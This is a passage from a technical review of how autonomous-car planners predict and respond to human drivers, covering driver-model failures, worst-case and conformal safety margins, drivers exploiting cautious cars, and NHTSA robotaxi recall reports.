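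They tried this on the driver model from a 2018 planner that predicts how people respond to the car's own movements. The model rewards a driver for keeping to a preferred speed, staying in lane, staying on the road and keeping away from other cars. The researchers took 5,581 leftward lane changes from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, and used inverse reinforcement learning to fit separate reward weights to each one. The fitting failed for 2,302 lane changes. The researchers placed each of the other 3,279 models in the situation it had been fitted to and gave it the exact future positions of the surrounding cars.

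| What happened | Real drivers | Fitted models |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lane | 100% | 40.2% |
| Collided | 0% | 26.7% |
| Stayed behind the car in front | 0% | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 0% | 15.0% |

The models that did change lanes moved later than the real drivers. They crossed the line 0.85 s behind the car in front on average, compared with 1.05 s for the real drivers, and were closing on it faster.

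Many of the collisions came from how the reward represents danger. The model applies a penalty within a fixed area around each car. When a real driver moved into a busy left lane, they entered this area, and the program could fit that behavior only by giving the collision penalty a low weight. With that low weight, the fitted model stayed in its lane to avoid the penalty on the left, then hit the car in front, which the real driver had changed lanes to avoid. More recordings would not fix this flaw in the reward. Siebinga and colleagues suggest basing the penalty on the time left before a collision rather than on distance.

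A planner with this model would brake for collisions that the human was never going to cause, and it might speed up beside a driver who was about to change lane. The study did not connect the model to a planner, so it does not measure how often the planner would make either mistake. The modelled drivers also looked only 0.2 s ahead, which probably made them worse. The results are strong evidence against this model and a reason to be cautious about others with similar distance penalties.

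Measures in newer studies can hide the same fault. Khakpour and colleagues' 2026 comparison of driver models, for example, used average position error. A simulated car that overlaps a vehicle in the next lane may be only a couple of metres from where the real driver was, so a collision can count as a small error. Pham and colleagues also counted near-collisions among their simulated cars, which is more informative. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) proposes a framework for evaluating the complete controller as well as its driver model.

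### Planning for the worst driver

One remedy is to rely less on the model. Christie and Losey (2026), in *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games*, treat the human as an opponent in the planner itself. The robot chooses its actions by solving

min over u, max over d, of J(x, u, d)

where J is the robot's total cost, including the cost of getting too close to the person. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability solves a similar game about the distance between two cars, whereas this game also includes progress towards the goal. The robot has to commit to a whole sequence of actions before the opponent replies. This makes the plan more cautious than one that allows for later reactions, although the robot does replan at every step.

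An exact solution is usually too slow to compute, and in a driving simulation it took more than an hour. The method therefore starts from a simplified version of the problem and improves the result by random search. An inner loop changes the human's actions to raise the cost, and an outer loop changes the robot's actions to lower it. In the same simulation, the method gave lower costs than two existing approximations.

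If the opponent can do anything, the robot will keep away from people and may freeze. The designer therefore sets a safety margin λ, which limits how far the opponent can depart from a predicted sequence of actions d̂:

‖d − d̂‖² ≤ λ

The left-hand side is the sum of squared differences over the whole plan. Suppose the planner predicts that a driver will brake at 2 m/s² for ten steps. If λ is 10, the plan covers a driver who brakes at only 1 m/s² throughout, because ten squared differences of 1 add up to 10. It also covers a driver who starts braking two steps late, because two squared differences of 2 add up to 8. It does not cover a driver who never brakes, because that would require a λ of 40.

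A small λ excludes drastic actions however attractive they are to the driver. Sadigh and colleagues' δ, even when small, allows a drastic action if the learned reward barely distinguishes it from the expected one.

Christie and Losey tested different values of λ in a simulation where a robot moved among one to ten people. Larger margins led to fewer collisions and longer routes. They then gave the robot the wrong model of a person, for example one that predicted the person would avoid the robot when the simulated person followed it. Collisions were generally rarest when the model was right, so the margin did not fully make up for a wrong model.

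They also compared their method with an existing approximation in a study with 24 people, who walked around a room assembling a tower while a small drone circled it. With the new method, the drone came within half a metre of people significantly less often and completed at least as many laps. People also rated it as safer. Both methods treated the human as an opponent, so the study does not measure how much progress a robot loses by planning that way.

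### Setting error margins from past data

Conformal prediction lets engineers set a margin from recorded errors instead of choosing one by hand. They first run a predictor on past encounters that it was not trained on. For each encounter, they record the largest distance between the predicted and actual paths. They sort the N errors and use the one in position

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the share of misses they will accept and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 encounters and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 1.5 m, the planner keeps an extra 1.5 m away from the predicted path. The driver in the next encounter will then stay within that margin with a probability of at least 90%.

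The method needs no assumption about how rational drivers are and works with any predictor. It does require the past and future encounters to be *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint probability. In practice, the next encounter has to come from the same mixture of drivers and situations as the past ones.

The 90% is also an average over that mixture. Suppose one driver in ten is distracted, and the margin covers 98% of attentive drivers but only 18% of distracted ones. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 18% = 90%, so the guarantee holds even though the margin does not cover most of the drivers who depart from the model.

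### Margins that change how people drive

Adding a margin changes how the car drives, and other drivers respond to the change. Suppose engineers record the model's prediction errors while their car merges assertively and most people brake for it. A margin based on those errors makes the car hang back, so people stop making room, and the recorded errors no longer match how they behave. New recordings would lead to a new margin, which would change the car's driving again.

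Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call this *endogenous distribution shift*. They simulated two or three vehicles crossing paths and compared a margin set once with margins recalculated after each round of driving. In one version, they also retrained the predictor after each round. Only one vehicle used a margin in the two-vehicle simulations, but all three did in the three-vehicle simulations.

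| Vehicles | How the margin was set | Accepted misses | Actual misses | Runs with a collision | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Once | 15% | 0.3% | 0% | 90.5% |
| Two | Repeatedly | 15% | 12.35% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| Two | Repeatedly, with retraining | 15% | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97% |
| Three | Once | 10% | 40.4% | 2.33% | 88.5% |
| Three | Repeatedly | 10% | 11.03% | 1% | 87.5% |
| Three | Repeatedly, with retraining | 10% | 7.1% | 0% | 97% |

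The margin that was set once was far too cautious with two vehicles and sometimes led to deadlock. With three vehicles, it missed four times as often as intended. Engineers cannot correct for the shift by always widening the margin, because the error can go in either direction.

Repeated calibration works if each round changes the margin less than the previous round did. Binny and Dixit prove that the process settles when a change in the margin has a small enough effect on everyone's behaviour. The guarantee applies only after the process has settled. With three vehicles and no retraining, the margins began to change again when the researchers ran extra rounds. Collision-avoiding software controlled all the vehicles, and it may respond more consistently than people do.

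The rounds before the margin settles are a problem on a real road, because the car is already driving among people. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, provide a guarantee for every round. They start with a margin large enough to be safe and reduce it gradually, allowing each time for the response that the reduction itself could cause:

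new margin = q + κ × |new margin − old margin|

Here q is the margin that the latest data would justify, and κ is an upper limit on how far the other person could move for each metre the margin changes. Suppose the old margin is 2 m, q is 0.8 m and κ is 0.25. The new margin is 1.04 m, since 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.96 = 1.04, where 0.96 m is the change from the old margin. Ordinary recalibration would set the margin to 0.8 m.

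The researchers simulated a car passing a pedestrian who moves away from it, using a predictor that ignores this reaction. The target was for the pedestrian to stay within the margin in 90% of runs. When the margin was set only once, this happened in almost no runs. Ordinary recalibration did as badly in the early rounds but recovered later, while the new method met the target throughout. These figures are not collision rates, since a pedestrian who leaves the margin by moving away from the car may be safe.

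In a second simulation with six quadcopters, no method had any collisions. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other quadcopters, which had been trained together to avoid collisions and barely changed their behaviour when the margin changed.

The guarantee depends on κ, which the formula requires to be below 1. This is plausible for a pedestrian who drifts further away as a car approaches. But at a merge, a driver may yield if the autonomous car moves now and keep going if it moves half a second later. A small change in the margin can then change the driver's position by many metres, and κ may be far above 1.

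Safety filters can cause the same kind of shift. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) use conformal prediction to correct a learned safety value V. They subtract a margin based on how much V has overestimated safety in the past, and the filter takes over when the result is zero or less. They acknowledge that this correction changes when the filter acts, so the car may reach different states from those in the calibration data. They therefore run the finished system again and calculate a separate guarantee from those runs. This guarantee accounts for the filter's switching but still assumes that later drives resemble the test runs.

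Recorded traffic can also be a poor guide when the car's plan looks ordinary. *Beyond Policy Support* (October 2026) uses the term *interaction distribution shift* for cases where the car's path is common in the data but does not fit what the surrounding cars did. For example, many recordings may show a car pulling into a gap, but few show it doing so in front of a driver who keeps going. The method measures how well the data support the combination, without predicting how the driver would respond. It can therefore identify a plan that has little support in the recordings but cannot establish whether the plan is safe.

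*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, November 2026) extended this approach to teams of robots that affect each other. In one simulation, ground and aerial robots moved in formation around obstacles, and the researchers updated the margins ten times, using 300 runs each time. When the researchers allowed for the shift, the margins shrank and still met the 90% target. Without that allowance, coverage fell below the target after the first update and more robots hit obstacles. Coverage for the aerial robots also fell below the target when each robot calibrated its own margin without allowing for changes in the others' margins.

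In one of their tests, Cherenson and Panagou could calculate how strongly their robots would respond to a new margin because they knew the robots' control software. Engineers have no formula for how human drivers would respond and would have to estimate it from traffic. That estimate could become outdated if drivers learn to take advantage of a cautious car's tendency to back off.

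## Drivers who learn to exploit a cautious car

A driver who keeps going at a merge may be distracted and unaware of the autonomous car, or may have noticed it and expect it to back off. The filter prevents a collision in both cases, but the driver who expected the car to back off learns that pushing in works. A reliable override can therefore make pushing in more common.

### The driver's best response

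Suppose the autonomous car has right of way at the merge, and the rewards are the same as in the earlier merging example. Each cell gives the driver's reward, then the car's.

| | Car gives way | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Driver yields | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Driver pushes in | 1, 0 | −1, −2 |

If the car always gives way, the driver earns 1 by pushing in and 0 by yielding, so pushing in is the best response. If the car gives way with probability *p*, pushing in earns an average of *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. Pushing in is then better than yielding only if the car gives way more than half the time.

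The loss of 1 might represent hard braking and a fright. If the driver loses *c* instead, the car has to keep going in more than 1/(1 + *c*) of encounters to make pushing in a net loss on average. This threshold is half of encounters for a loss of 1, a fifth for a loss of 4, and a hundredth for a crash with a loss of 99. Human drivers may deter each other this way without often colliding, because there is always a small chance that the other driver has not looked and may not yield.

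A worst-case filter removes that chance. Once the driver has committed to pushing in, the car does better by giving way (0 rather than −2), and the filter ensures it does. Any driver who knows this can act as the leader. Oh and colleagues' optimality theorem does not account for this kind of learning.

### A model of drivers who learn

Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans*, extend this reasoning to a whole population. Many human drivers meet many autonomous cars in pairs. In each encounter, each side is either cooperative or aggressive and does not change its mind. Over time, drivers move towards whichever choice has earned them more. One of the learning rules is

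dh/dt = h (1 − h) (E_C − E_D)

The symbols mean the following:

- h is the share of drivers who cooperate.
- E_C is a cooperative driver's average reward, given how often the cars cooperate.
- E_D is an aggressive driver's average reward.

Under this rule, drivers copy others who earn more. Under one of the other two rules, they switch when the alternative earns more than the population's average, and under the other, they switch when it earns more than their current choice. All three rules move h in the same direction, and the main simulations mix them equally. Drivers learn only from their rewards, because crashes are too rare for one person to estimate the risk from experience.

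The numbers come from a simulated encounter on a narrow road with gravel at the sides. A cooperative autonomous car slows down and keeps a safety distance that depends on the other car's speed. If the human doesn't slow down, keeping this distance forces the autonomous car onto the gravel, where it has to drive much more slowly and may crash. An aggressive autonomous car ignores the safety distance. The results below are for one group of settings.

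| | Driver's reward | Car's reward | Risk per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 65.5 | 65.5 | 0.00078 |
| Only the car cooperates | 96.8 | 17.9 | 0.00109 |
| Only the driver cooperates | 17.9 | 96.8 | 0.00109 |
| Neither cooperates | −69.2 | −69.2 | 0.00147 |

Drivers earn the same average reward from driving aggressively as from cooperating when the autonomous cars cooperate in 74% of encounters. Above that rate, drivers become more aggressive, and below it they become more cooperative.

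Zhang and colleagues compare three controllers. The worst-case controller always cooperates. The equilibrium controller brings both sides to a Nash equilibrium, which is 74% cooperation for each. Their own controller also aims for 74% cooperation by the cars, but it adjusts this figure to keep the drivers cooperative. If only 90% of drivers cooperate when the target is 100%, the cars cooperate in 64% of encounters until aggression stops paying. Putting the rewards and risks above into the model gives these results:

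| Controller | Cars that cooperate | Drivers who cooperate | Combined reward | Risk per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case, at the start | 100% | 90% | 129 | 0.00081 |
| Worst-case, in the long run | 100% | 0% | 115 | 0.00109 |
| Equilibrium | 74% | 74% | 106 | 0.00095 |
| Zhang and colleagues' controller | 74% | 100% | 127 | 0.00086 |

The worst-case controller starts out safest, but its risk rises by about a third as drivers learn to exploit it. In the long run, the new controller has about 21% less risk and a higher combined reward.

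However, the controller achieves this by ignoring the safety distance in 26% of encounters, even though every driver now cooperates. Those drivers get the reward of 17.9 that the car used to get. Engineers could not put the controller behind a worst-case filter, because the filter would block the aggression that keeps drivers cooperative.

The advantage also depends on the situation. Zhang and colleagues used three other groups of settings:

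- In one, which they compare to a road with falling rocks, the worst-case controller is the safest but gives up reward. Its combined reward is 69, while a car that keeps drivers cooperative could reach about 105 with 9% more risk.
- In another, which stands for an ordinary lane change, the worst-case controller earns the most but is not the safest. The difference in risk is tiny, at 0.00073 against 0.000728, and to achieve it the cars would have to be aggressive in about 99% of encounters.
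- In the last, which stands for a lane change at high speed, the worst-case controller has both the highest reward and the lowest risk.

In the model, worst-case control can become less safe as people adapt, but abandoning it improves safety substantially in only one of the four cases. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real drivers and cars can change what they do during an encounter. This matters because the −69.2 that deters aggressive drivers arises only if neither side backs down.

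### Do people exploit machines?

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people treat cooperative machines worse than cooperative people. In nine online experiments, participants played games for small sums of money, knowing whether their partner was a human or an AI program. The program cooperated about as often as people did in the same game.

| Game | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with AI |
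|---|---|---|
| Trust (second player) | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity (final move) | 43% | 22% |

Chicken is the game most like a merge. Two players who both yield get 70 points each. If only one yields, that player gets 20 and the other gets 100, and if neither yields, both get nothing. Pushing in earns more on average than yielding when the partner yields more than 40% of the time. If the partner yields 69% of the time, pushing in earns an average of 69 points and yielding earns about 55. Most people still yielded, but fewer yielded to a machine than to a person.

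In Chicken, 67% of players expected a human partner to cooperate and 70% expected the program to, so mistrust does not explain the gap. A wish to beat the machine doesn't explain it either. In the stag hunt, where a player can finish ahead of a cooperative partner only by giving up points, the difference between human and AI partners was not statistically significant. Participants who exploited the program in the reciprocity game felt less guilty than those who exploited a person.

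The effect was weaker when Karpus and colleagues repeated Chicken with different descriptions of the program. They attribute this partly to less exploitation and partly to greater caution during the COVID-19 pandemic. This is a reason not to apply the large gap in the trust game to driving. In the trust game, the second player already knows that the partner has cooperated and can exploit them without risk.

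The original participants lived in the United States. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan. In the trust game, 66% of second players cooperated with a human and 56% with the program, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two rates were almost identical. People who exploited the program rated their guilt at 2.5 on average in Japan and 0.7 in the United States, on a scale from 0 to 6. Drivers in some countries may therefore learn to exploit a cautious car more than drivers in others.

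### Driving games and simulators

*Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes an online game in which a participant and a self-driving car met at a one-lane bridge 20 times. The car closer to the bridge had right of way, and participants earned more if they crossed sooner. In the control group, the self-driving car always backed off to avoid a collision. Of the 18 participants in this group, 16 took the bridge when the self-driving car had right of way, and all 16 did so again. Only 32% of the group described their own driving as fair, which suggests that many knew they were behaving badly, but they stood to lose only a few cents.

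Simulators with a steering wheel and pedals are closer to real driving. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) analysed how 50 licensed drivers from New York City interacted with three kinds of autonomous car at a virtual intersection. One always yielded, one never yielded, and one imitated how people respond to each other. The trial counts show how often the human went first.

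| Autonomous car | Human went first, all trials | Human went first when the car had right of way |
|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 76% | 72% |
| Imitates people | 58% | 45% |
| Never yields | 5% | 4% |

Drivers took the opportunities that the yielding car gave them. But a driver who goes first after another car has stopped may just be accepting an offer, and the analysis does not test whether drivers became bolder from one trial to the next. The clearest sign of a change in driving is that, where nobody had clear right of way, drivers accelerated earlier when facing the yielding car, even in trials where that car eventually crossed first.

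Drivers also differ in how they respond to automated cars. In *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, aggressive drivers were more likely to take advantage of defensive automated cars than of human-driven ones, while moderate and defensive drivers were not. The aggressive drivers also felt more anxious and less safe around the automated cars, so some of their behaviour may have come from frustration rather than calculation. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, all the participants who noticed that automated cars drove differently changed their own driving, but not all in the same way.

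### Evidence from roads

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) looked for this behaviour in recordings made by Waymo's autonomous cars. It compared 706 times a human driver cut in ahead of a Waymo car with 3,172 times one cut in ahead of another human driver.

| | Ahead of a Waymo car | Ahead of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
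| Median gap at similar speeds | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |

Drivers typically left Waymo cars about 2 m less room, but they made fewer of the closest cut-ins. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that drivers may be exploiting a car they expect to give way, or may have judged correctly that the car's steady braking makes a smaller gap safe.

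The higher speed of drivers who cut in ahead of Waymo cars has been read as a sign of exploitation, but this is doubtful because a car that is already in front and moving faster is pulling away. The median driver was 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo car, which widens the gap by almost 2 m every second. In 91% of these cut-ins, the gap was not closing at the moment of entry. It can still shrink afterwards, as in one example where the driver braked after cutting in and the gap fell from 7.6 m to 5 m.

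Waymo cars also leave more space in front of them, which may attract different cut-ins from those that human drivers face. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) addresses a similar problem in a simulator study of 63 drivers. It separates changes in average safety margins that occur because drivers behave differently from those that occur because they end up following different vehicles. The Waymo comparison cannot fully separate such effects, and its recordings last only nine seconds each, too short to show one driver learning over months.

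Earlier road studies had similar results. Alhuraish and colleagues describe a field experiment in which people accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely when they interacted with an automated car, and two studies in which drivers followed automated cars more closely than human-driven ones. A survey in *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* gives some evidence against a general loss of caution, since pedestrians reported more caution towards automated vehicles than towards human-driven ones in all but one scenario. But what people report may differ from what they do after crossing in front of such cars every day.

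### Earning respect without threatening a collision

There are strong objections to letting the car occasionally refuse to give way, the obvious remedy suggested by the payoff table. The threat deters drivers only if the car sometimes carries it out, which can hurt passengers and anyone nearby. It also can't deter a driver who has not seen the car, and the car often can't distinguish that driver from one who is pushing in on purpose. Even a deliberate queue-jumper does not deserve a crash. Zhang and colleagues could reply that their controller lowers the total risk, but it does so by deliberately exposing cooperative drivers to danger, and only a simple model supports their figure for the reduction.

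Cooper and colleagues rule out crashing as a punishment. Their car instead chooses the behaviour that maximises its own reward while keeping the other driver's reward at or below a set limit. After a participant took the bridge out of turn, the car entered first in the next round and crossed slowly, sounding its horn and blocking the participant for about 18 seconds. If the participant then followed the rules, the car went back to cooperating. Of the 31 people who took the bridge out of turn at least once, 17 did so again, compared with all 16 in the control group.

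This is good evidence that a penalty in lost time can work, but the game made the penalty easy to apply. The same two players met again within seconds, whereas a driver who cuts in front of a car on a real road may never meet it again. Blocking a road also delays everyone behind. The researchers did not test the horn separately, so it may account for some of the effect.

A car could instead keep the override but claim its right of way earlier. Many cautious cars slow down as soon as another driver might not yield, so pushing in has no downside for that driver. A firmer planner would hold its speed and position until the safety filter had to override it. Suppose a driver still gains 1 by pushing in if the car gives way early, but getting close enough to trigger the filter reduces that payoff by 1.5 for a nervous driver and 0.5 for a bold one. Against the firmer planner, the nervous driver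 would lose 0.5 by pushing in and so will yield, while the bold driver would still gain 0.5.

If the planner holds the car's course with probability *q*, the nervous driver expects 1 − 1.5*q* from pushing in, so the car has to hold its course more than two thirds of the time to deter that driver. A mild penalty has to be much more frequent than the threat of a crash to deter drivers. Alhuraish and colleagues ask whether autonomous cars should vary their behaviour a little to make exploitation harder. They also recommend leaving an extra 2 m of space for cut-ins, which would protect the car in each encounter but could invite more cut-ins.

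Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Cooper and colleagues tested a car that claims the right of way early and has a safety override. The simulator results are somewhat encouraging because drivers let the never-yielding car go first in 95% of trials, even though they often had right of way. If drivers responded the same way to a firm car with an override, the override would rarely have to act. But those drivers had no chance to discover that the car would stop at the last moment, and some drivers on real roads would discover it.

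If the other driver is distracted, holding course also means that the car brakes later and harder, with less room for errors in the filter's model, such as the steering delay in Leung and colleagues' tests. The car also needs to have the right of way. *Confident but incomplete* describes a T-intersection where drivers must give way to traffic from the right. When two cars want to turn left and a third wants to go straight on, each has to yield to another, so somebody has to give up their priority before anyone can move.

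## Wrong predictions and unnecessary braking on public roads

When a company in the United States finds a safety defect in its autonomous cars, it must report a recall to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety. The cars usually stay on the road, because the company can fix the fault with a software update. The recall reports of the last few years describe crashes in which the car acted on a wrong prediction about another vehicle and others in which it braked unnecessarily.

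### Trusting a wrong prediction

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of a city bus in San Francisco. The bus had two sections joined by a hinge. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), Cruise explains that its software detected both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop, but the rear section then hid the front one. The software calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward and predicted that the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late when the bus slowed down. Cruise blamed a software version it had introduced that January and updated all its cars two days after the crash.

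A filter that follows Responsibility-Sensitive Safety would have accounted for sudden braking by the bus, whatever the planner predicted. But it would have needed an accurate speed for the bus. With the response time and braking rates from the earlier example, a car travelling at 10 m/s needs a gap of 7.1 m behind a bus at the same speed, and 12.3 m behind one that has slowed to 4 m/s. A filter that took the bus's speed from the same faulty software could have accepted a gap about 5 m too short.

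On 11 December 2023, two robotaxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Alphabet, hit the same pickup in Phoenix within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle. The truck was driving straight along a turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the lane beside it. The first Waymo car came up from behind and hit the pickup, and the tow truck kept going until the second car hit it too. Both collisions were at low relative speed and nobody was hurt. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software may have predicted the pickup's movement wrongly because the pickup was not in line behind the truck. Waymo does not specify where its cars expected the pickup to go. It fixed the problem with a new software release.

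Nobody was driving the pickup, so a better estimate of a driver's rationality would not have helped. Tracking model confidence might have helped, because the pickup kept moving in the same odd way and any prediction that it would straighten out would have kept failing. The second collision also points to a risk of large fleets, where cars with the same software can make the same mistake one after another.

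In Las Vegas on 8 April 2025, a human-driven passenger car edged out of a driveway towards the lane of an unoccupied Zoox robotaxi. According to Zoox, the robotaxi predicted that the car would proceed, so it slowed down and steered to the right (Claims Journal, 2025). The driver instead stopped to let the robotaxi pass, and the two vehicles collided. No one was injured. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox describes the error as an "inaccurately confident prediction".

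In the earlier merge examples, the danger was a driver who failed to yield. Here the driver yielded, but the cars still collided because the robotaxi had planned its path expecting the driver not to yield. Assuming that another driver will be uncooperative is therefore not always cautious. A worst-case filter would have allowed for the driver either stopping or pulling out, but it might also have braked every time a car crept forward in a driveway, which is common.

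Zoox found that the fault could cause a collision only at speeds above 40 mph (64 km/h). The company does not explain why, but stopping distance is a likely reason. With half a second's delay and braking at 6 m/s², a car needs about 36 m to stop from 40 mph and about 22 m from 30 mph, so a robotaxi has more chance to correct a wrong prediction at the lower speed. Zoox first stopped operating all its driverless cars, then let them return to areas with lower speeds, and updated the software on every car by 17 April.

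The phrase "inaccurately confident" would fit a planner whose rationality parameter β was too high and, equally, a neural network that predicts too narrow a range of paths, like the one that failed in Nakamura and Bansal's stop-sign scene. Zoox does not identify the type of model, and neither do Cruise or Waymo in their reports.

### Merging without yielding in 2026

In August 2026, Avride, whose cars carry Uber passengers in Dallas, issued the recall that most resembles the merging example. NHTSA had opened an investigation in May after 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, one of which allegedly caused a minor injury. NHTSA's *Investigation* (2026) describes videos of the cars changing lanes into the path of vehicles beside them, or directly into those vehicles. In other crashes, the cars failed to slow for traffic ahead or hit stationary objects. NHTSA suspected "inappropriate assertiveness",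 the opposite of the frozen robot's problem.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), Avride says the software could merge or veer into the next lane "with high confidence" without yielding or leaving a safe margin. Some of these movements were abrupt steering corrections in response to another conflict. The reachability filters described earlier calculate an escape from one other car, which can lead into the path of a second.

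Each Avride car had an operator in the driver's seat who could take over as the last safety check. Avride acknowledges that the manoeuvres could begin with too little warning for the operator to prevent a crash. Its updates restrict sideways manoeuvres and block a lane change when the software identifies a possible conflict. Another update warns the operator of an impending collision.

The investigation began with crash reports, not a review of the software, and the crashes had several causes. The reports are strong evidence that the cars merged unsafely, but they do not show whether the cars predicted that other drivers would make room or failed to account for those drivers at all.

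Most other robotaxi recalls have not involved predicting drivers. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* lists Waymo's recalls up to June 2026, including those over flooded roads, telephone poles, gates and school buses. Only the one over the towed pickup involved another vehicle's motion. Zoox recalled software in July 2026 because it might not detect heavy smoke, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026).

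### Braking without need

Besides costing progress and comfort, a needless override on a real road can cause a crash, because somebody may be following.

Zoox had two such crashes within five days in April 2024, both in test cars with safety drivers. According to Zoox's chronology, a car in Las Vegas braked too hard for a cyclist alongside it just as a motorcyclist behind was speeding up, apparently to overtake. In San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind another Zoox car and crossed from one side of its lane to the other. The car wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard. Both motorcyclists ran into the back of the Zoox cars.

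NHTSA concluded that Zoox cars had contributed to four collisions with vulnerable road users, a category that includes cyclists and motorcyclists. Three of the collisions caused injuries (NHTSA, *Investigation*, 2025). Zoox updated its software and reported that neither problem had recurred since April 2024. It had argued that the problems were too rare and too minor to count as a safety defect, but it filed a recall in March 2025.

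How hard a safety override brakes can determine whether a following driver stops in time. Suppose an autonomous car is travelling at 10 m/s with a motorcyclist 10 m behind it at the same speed, and the motorcyclist takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². The motorcyclist needs 18.3 m to stop. If the car brakes at 4 m/s², it stops in 12.5 m and the motorcyclist stops 4.2 m behind it. If the car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 6.3 m and the motorcyclist hits it. A filter that brakes fully for a cyclist ahead without accounting for traffic behind would cause this crash. A filter that brakes gradually would be less likely to cause it, provided it started braking early enough.

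Cruise recalled its whole fleet for a similar fault in August 2024. Its cars could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist suddenly approached from behind. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) lists three possible causes: a wrong prediction of the approaching road user's path, less precise sensor readings at close range, and a mistaken response to something ahead. So wrong predictions can cause needless braking as well as late braking, and a company cannot fix both faults just by making its cars more or less cautious. Cruise responded with a series of updates to perception, prediction and planning.

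Cruise told the regulator that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do. It disagreed that a recall was necessary but agreed to one to settle the matter (Insurance Journal, 2024). The comparison may be right, but the recall report does not include the figures behind it.

The same investigation covered cars that stopped and remained in place, a real-world problem similar to the frozen robot. NHTSA found that the risk depended heavily on where the car had stopped and how visible it was. None of the cases it reviewed led to a crash or an injury.

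Hard braking can also hurt the people inside the car. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* summarises a TechCrunch review of workplace injury data from 2024 and 2025. Transdev, a company that employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, mostly from aggressive braking. One of the injured drivers, in Phoenix, missed more than 150 days of work after a car braked for no known reason. But some of the braking may have been justified. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* describes a test driver who needed 175 days off after a Waymo car braked hard for children in its path.

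### Whether the updates worked

| Recall | Vehicles | Software updated | Report filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, articulated bus | 300 | 25 March 2023 | 3 April 2023 |
| Waymo, towed pickup | 444 | 20 December 2023 to 12 January 2024 | 16 February 2024 |
| Zoox, car in a driveway | 270 | 16–17 April 2025 | 1 May 2025 |
| Avride, unsafe lane changes | 223 | January to April 2026 | 19 August 2026 |
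| Cruise, hard braking | 1,194 | 2023 to May 2024 | August 2024 |
| Zoox, hard braking | 258 | July to November 2024 | 13 March 2025 |

In every case, the company had released its main fix before it filed the report. Cruise, Waymo and Zoox began updating their cars within nine days of the crashes that involved a wrong prediction. Zoox put temporary measures in place a day after each of its braking crashes, but the lasting fix took months. Wrong predictions may be faster to fix because an articulated bus or a towed pickup is a specific case that engineers can reproduce and correct. To reduce needless braking, they have to make the car less cautious in many situations without making it miss a real danger.

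The evidence that the updates worked comes mainly from the companies' own simulations and driving data. That is reasonable for a rare event such as meeting a pickup towed at an angle. For more common situations, later driving can show that a company was wrong. Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025 because they had passed stopped school buses. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query …* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry on 6 November 2026 into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo said the update was complete. The cars had failed to follow a traffic rule, but Waymo gave the same kind of assurance about the fix as those in the table.

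### Independent checks and missing override data

The recall reports contain very little about whether a separate system checks the planner. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), which concerns people lying next to a stationary car, Zoox mentions a "separate, parallel system" that detects impacts and alerts staff who assist the car remotely. This system acts after a collision, so it is not a safety filter in the sense used here.

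Avride's block on lane changes more closely resembles a safety override, since it can stop a manoeuvre the car would otherwise carry out. Avride does not state whether the block runs separately from the planner, or how hard it assumes a driver in the next lane might accelerate. If the block depends on the same prediction as the planner, neither will catch a confident mistake about the other driver.

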